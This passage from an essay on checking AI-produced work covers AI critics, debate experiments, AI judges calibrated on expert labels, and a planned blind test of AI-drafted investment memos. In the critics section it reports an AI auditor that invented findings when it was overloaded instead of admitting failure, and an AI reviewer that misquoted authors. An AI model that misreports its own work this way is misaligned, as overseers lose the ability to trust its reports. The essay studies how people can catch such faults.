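Some faults appear only when people use the work, as with the AI research ideas, so the best check on a judge's opinion is to track how the work turns out. But this is slow, and it takes many cases because luck affects outcomes. Suppose a good author's share recommendations beat the market 55% of the time. An investor would need about 780 independent recommendations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that record from coin flips. The investor should also track the recommendations that judges rejected, which is easy here because anyone can look up a share price.

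An AI system may have read how old cases turned out, and so may the analysts it competes with. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. A memo test can do the same with recent company accounts, but it takes longer than a test on old cases because the testers have to wait for the results.

### AI help for human judges

AI critics, systems that look for faults in a piece of work, have improved quickly. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which it trained partly on code in which people had planted bugs. People who used it wrote more thorough criticism than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. By 2026, general-purpose models were good critics without special training. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers. Litvak's best result cost about 30 cents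 a paper. Access to the right documents also matters. In astrophysics, a system that always fetched the cited papers found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%.

AI critics still invent faults. One scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* complained that an AI reviewer had misquoted the authors and then criticised them for the misquotation. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro recovered half of the planted errors when it read one document at a time. When it received a large batch, it recovered only 2.8% and made up findings instead of reporting that it had failed. A critic should therefore read one piece at a time and quote the passage it objects to, so that somebody can check the objection.

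A wrong suggestion can also mislead a good judge. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI system's advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

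Cardiologists did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. The AI system AMIE made clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, but the doctors caught most of them, and their assisted assessments contained fewer errors overall. They could also question AMIE, which corrected itself when they asked about a false statement. The organisers of a blind test can partly protect judges from bad advice by having them record their own verdict before they see the critic's comments. The controls then show whether the comments made the judges better or worse.

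In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. In an early experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), human judges who could not read the text being debated were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In a simpler experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people without relevant expertise discuss difficult questions with GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but these results give some reason to show judges the case against a piece of work when they are inclined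 to trust it.

### AI judges trained on expert verdicts

An AI judge can replace the human panel and assess thousands of pieces. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges built by the company Forum AI, which has an interest in the method's success. Experts wrote standards for the sources that AI systems cite when answering questions about the news, other experts labelled examples, and engineers adjusted the AI judge until it reproduced the labels. In identifying bad sources, the judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents that worked without expert guidance.

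This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of the experts' judgment. "Bad" was defined by the experts' own categories, which included commercial and state-controlled sources. The other two agents had to invent a scale without seeing any labelled examples, so they may have disagreed with the experts mostly about definitions. When the calibrated judge rated the sourcing of whole answers, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

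An AI judge that copies experts also copies their mistakes. If financial readers miss 55% of a certain kind of error, a perfect imitation of them will miss the same 55%. It may still do slightly better than the individual experts because it is more consistent, as Goldberg's formulas did against the clinicians they imitated. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards. Developers can reduce the problem by calibrating the judge on planted errors as well as expert verdicts, since a planted error is known to be an error whether or not any expert notices it.

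### A test for investment memos

Suppose an investment firm wants to know whether an AI system can draft the ten-page memos its committee reads before buying a company's shares. The firm could run the following test.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Work under test | 40 AI memos and 40 analysts' memos on the same 40 companies |
| Controls | 20 memos on other companies, each in a sound copy and a copy with one planted error |
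| Judges | 12 investment professionals from several firms, three for each memo |
| Time | Two hours for each memo, or 60 hours for each judge |
| Checking | Two further specialists verify every serious fault that a judge reports |

The AI system and the analysts receive the same files, template and page limit, and the organisers convert every memo to the same plain layout. Half the control memos come from AI and half from analysts, so that style doesn't give the controls away. Each planted error is large enough to change the recommendation. The errors include figures that contradict the accounts, faulty calculations, sources that don't support the claim, and omissions such as a loan that falls due next year. No judge reads two memos on the same company.

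Each judge works alone and scores the memo's facts, calculations, assumptions, risks and reasoning. The judge also lists any serious faults, giving the page and evidence for each, then sees an AI critic's comments and may add to the list. The specialists check the listed faults against the files without knowing who wrote the memo or whether it is a control. A memo fails if they confirm even one serious fault, however many judges liked it. The plan leaves out live questioning because no author could sensibly defend an error that the organisers planted.

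The firm should check the controls first and count the result only if the process catches at least 16 of the 20 planted errors and fails no more than two of the sound copies. Three judges who each found 45% of the errors independently would together catch 16 or more about three times in four, and the AI critic should improve those odds. If the process misses either target, the judges can't do this job in two hours, and the firm should ignore their verdict on the AI system.

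If the control results are good, the AI system passes when no more than two of its 40 memos fail. A system whose memos fail 3% of the time would pass nearly nine times in ten, while one whose memos fail 15% of the time would pass only about one time in twenty. If ten of the analysts' 40 memos fail, the firm is holding the AI system to a higher standard than its own staff. But 40 memos from each are too few to show that the AI system and the analysts are equally good. If both failed about 20% of the time, the firm would need about 200 memos from each to show that the AI system's failure rate was no more than ten percentage points higher.

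The judges alone would spend 720 hours on this, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the system passed, the firm could be fairly confident that the process would find serious faults in fewer than 15% of such memos. Since the process may miss a fifth of the faults, the true figure could be nearly 19%. The firm could then let this version of the system write first drafts about similar companies, from similar files, for an analyst to check before the committee sees them. A pass would not justify buying shares on the system's recommendation, because none of the judges could know which shares would rise.
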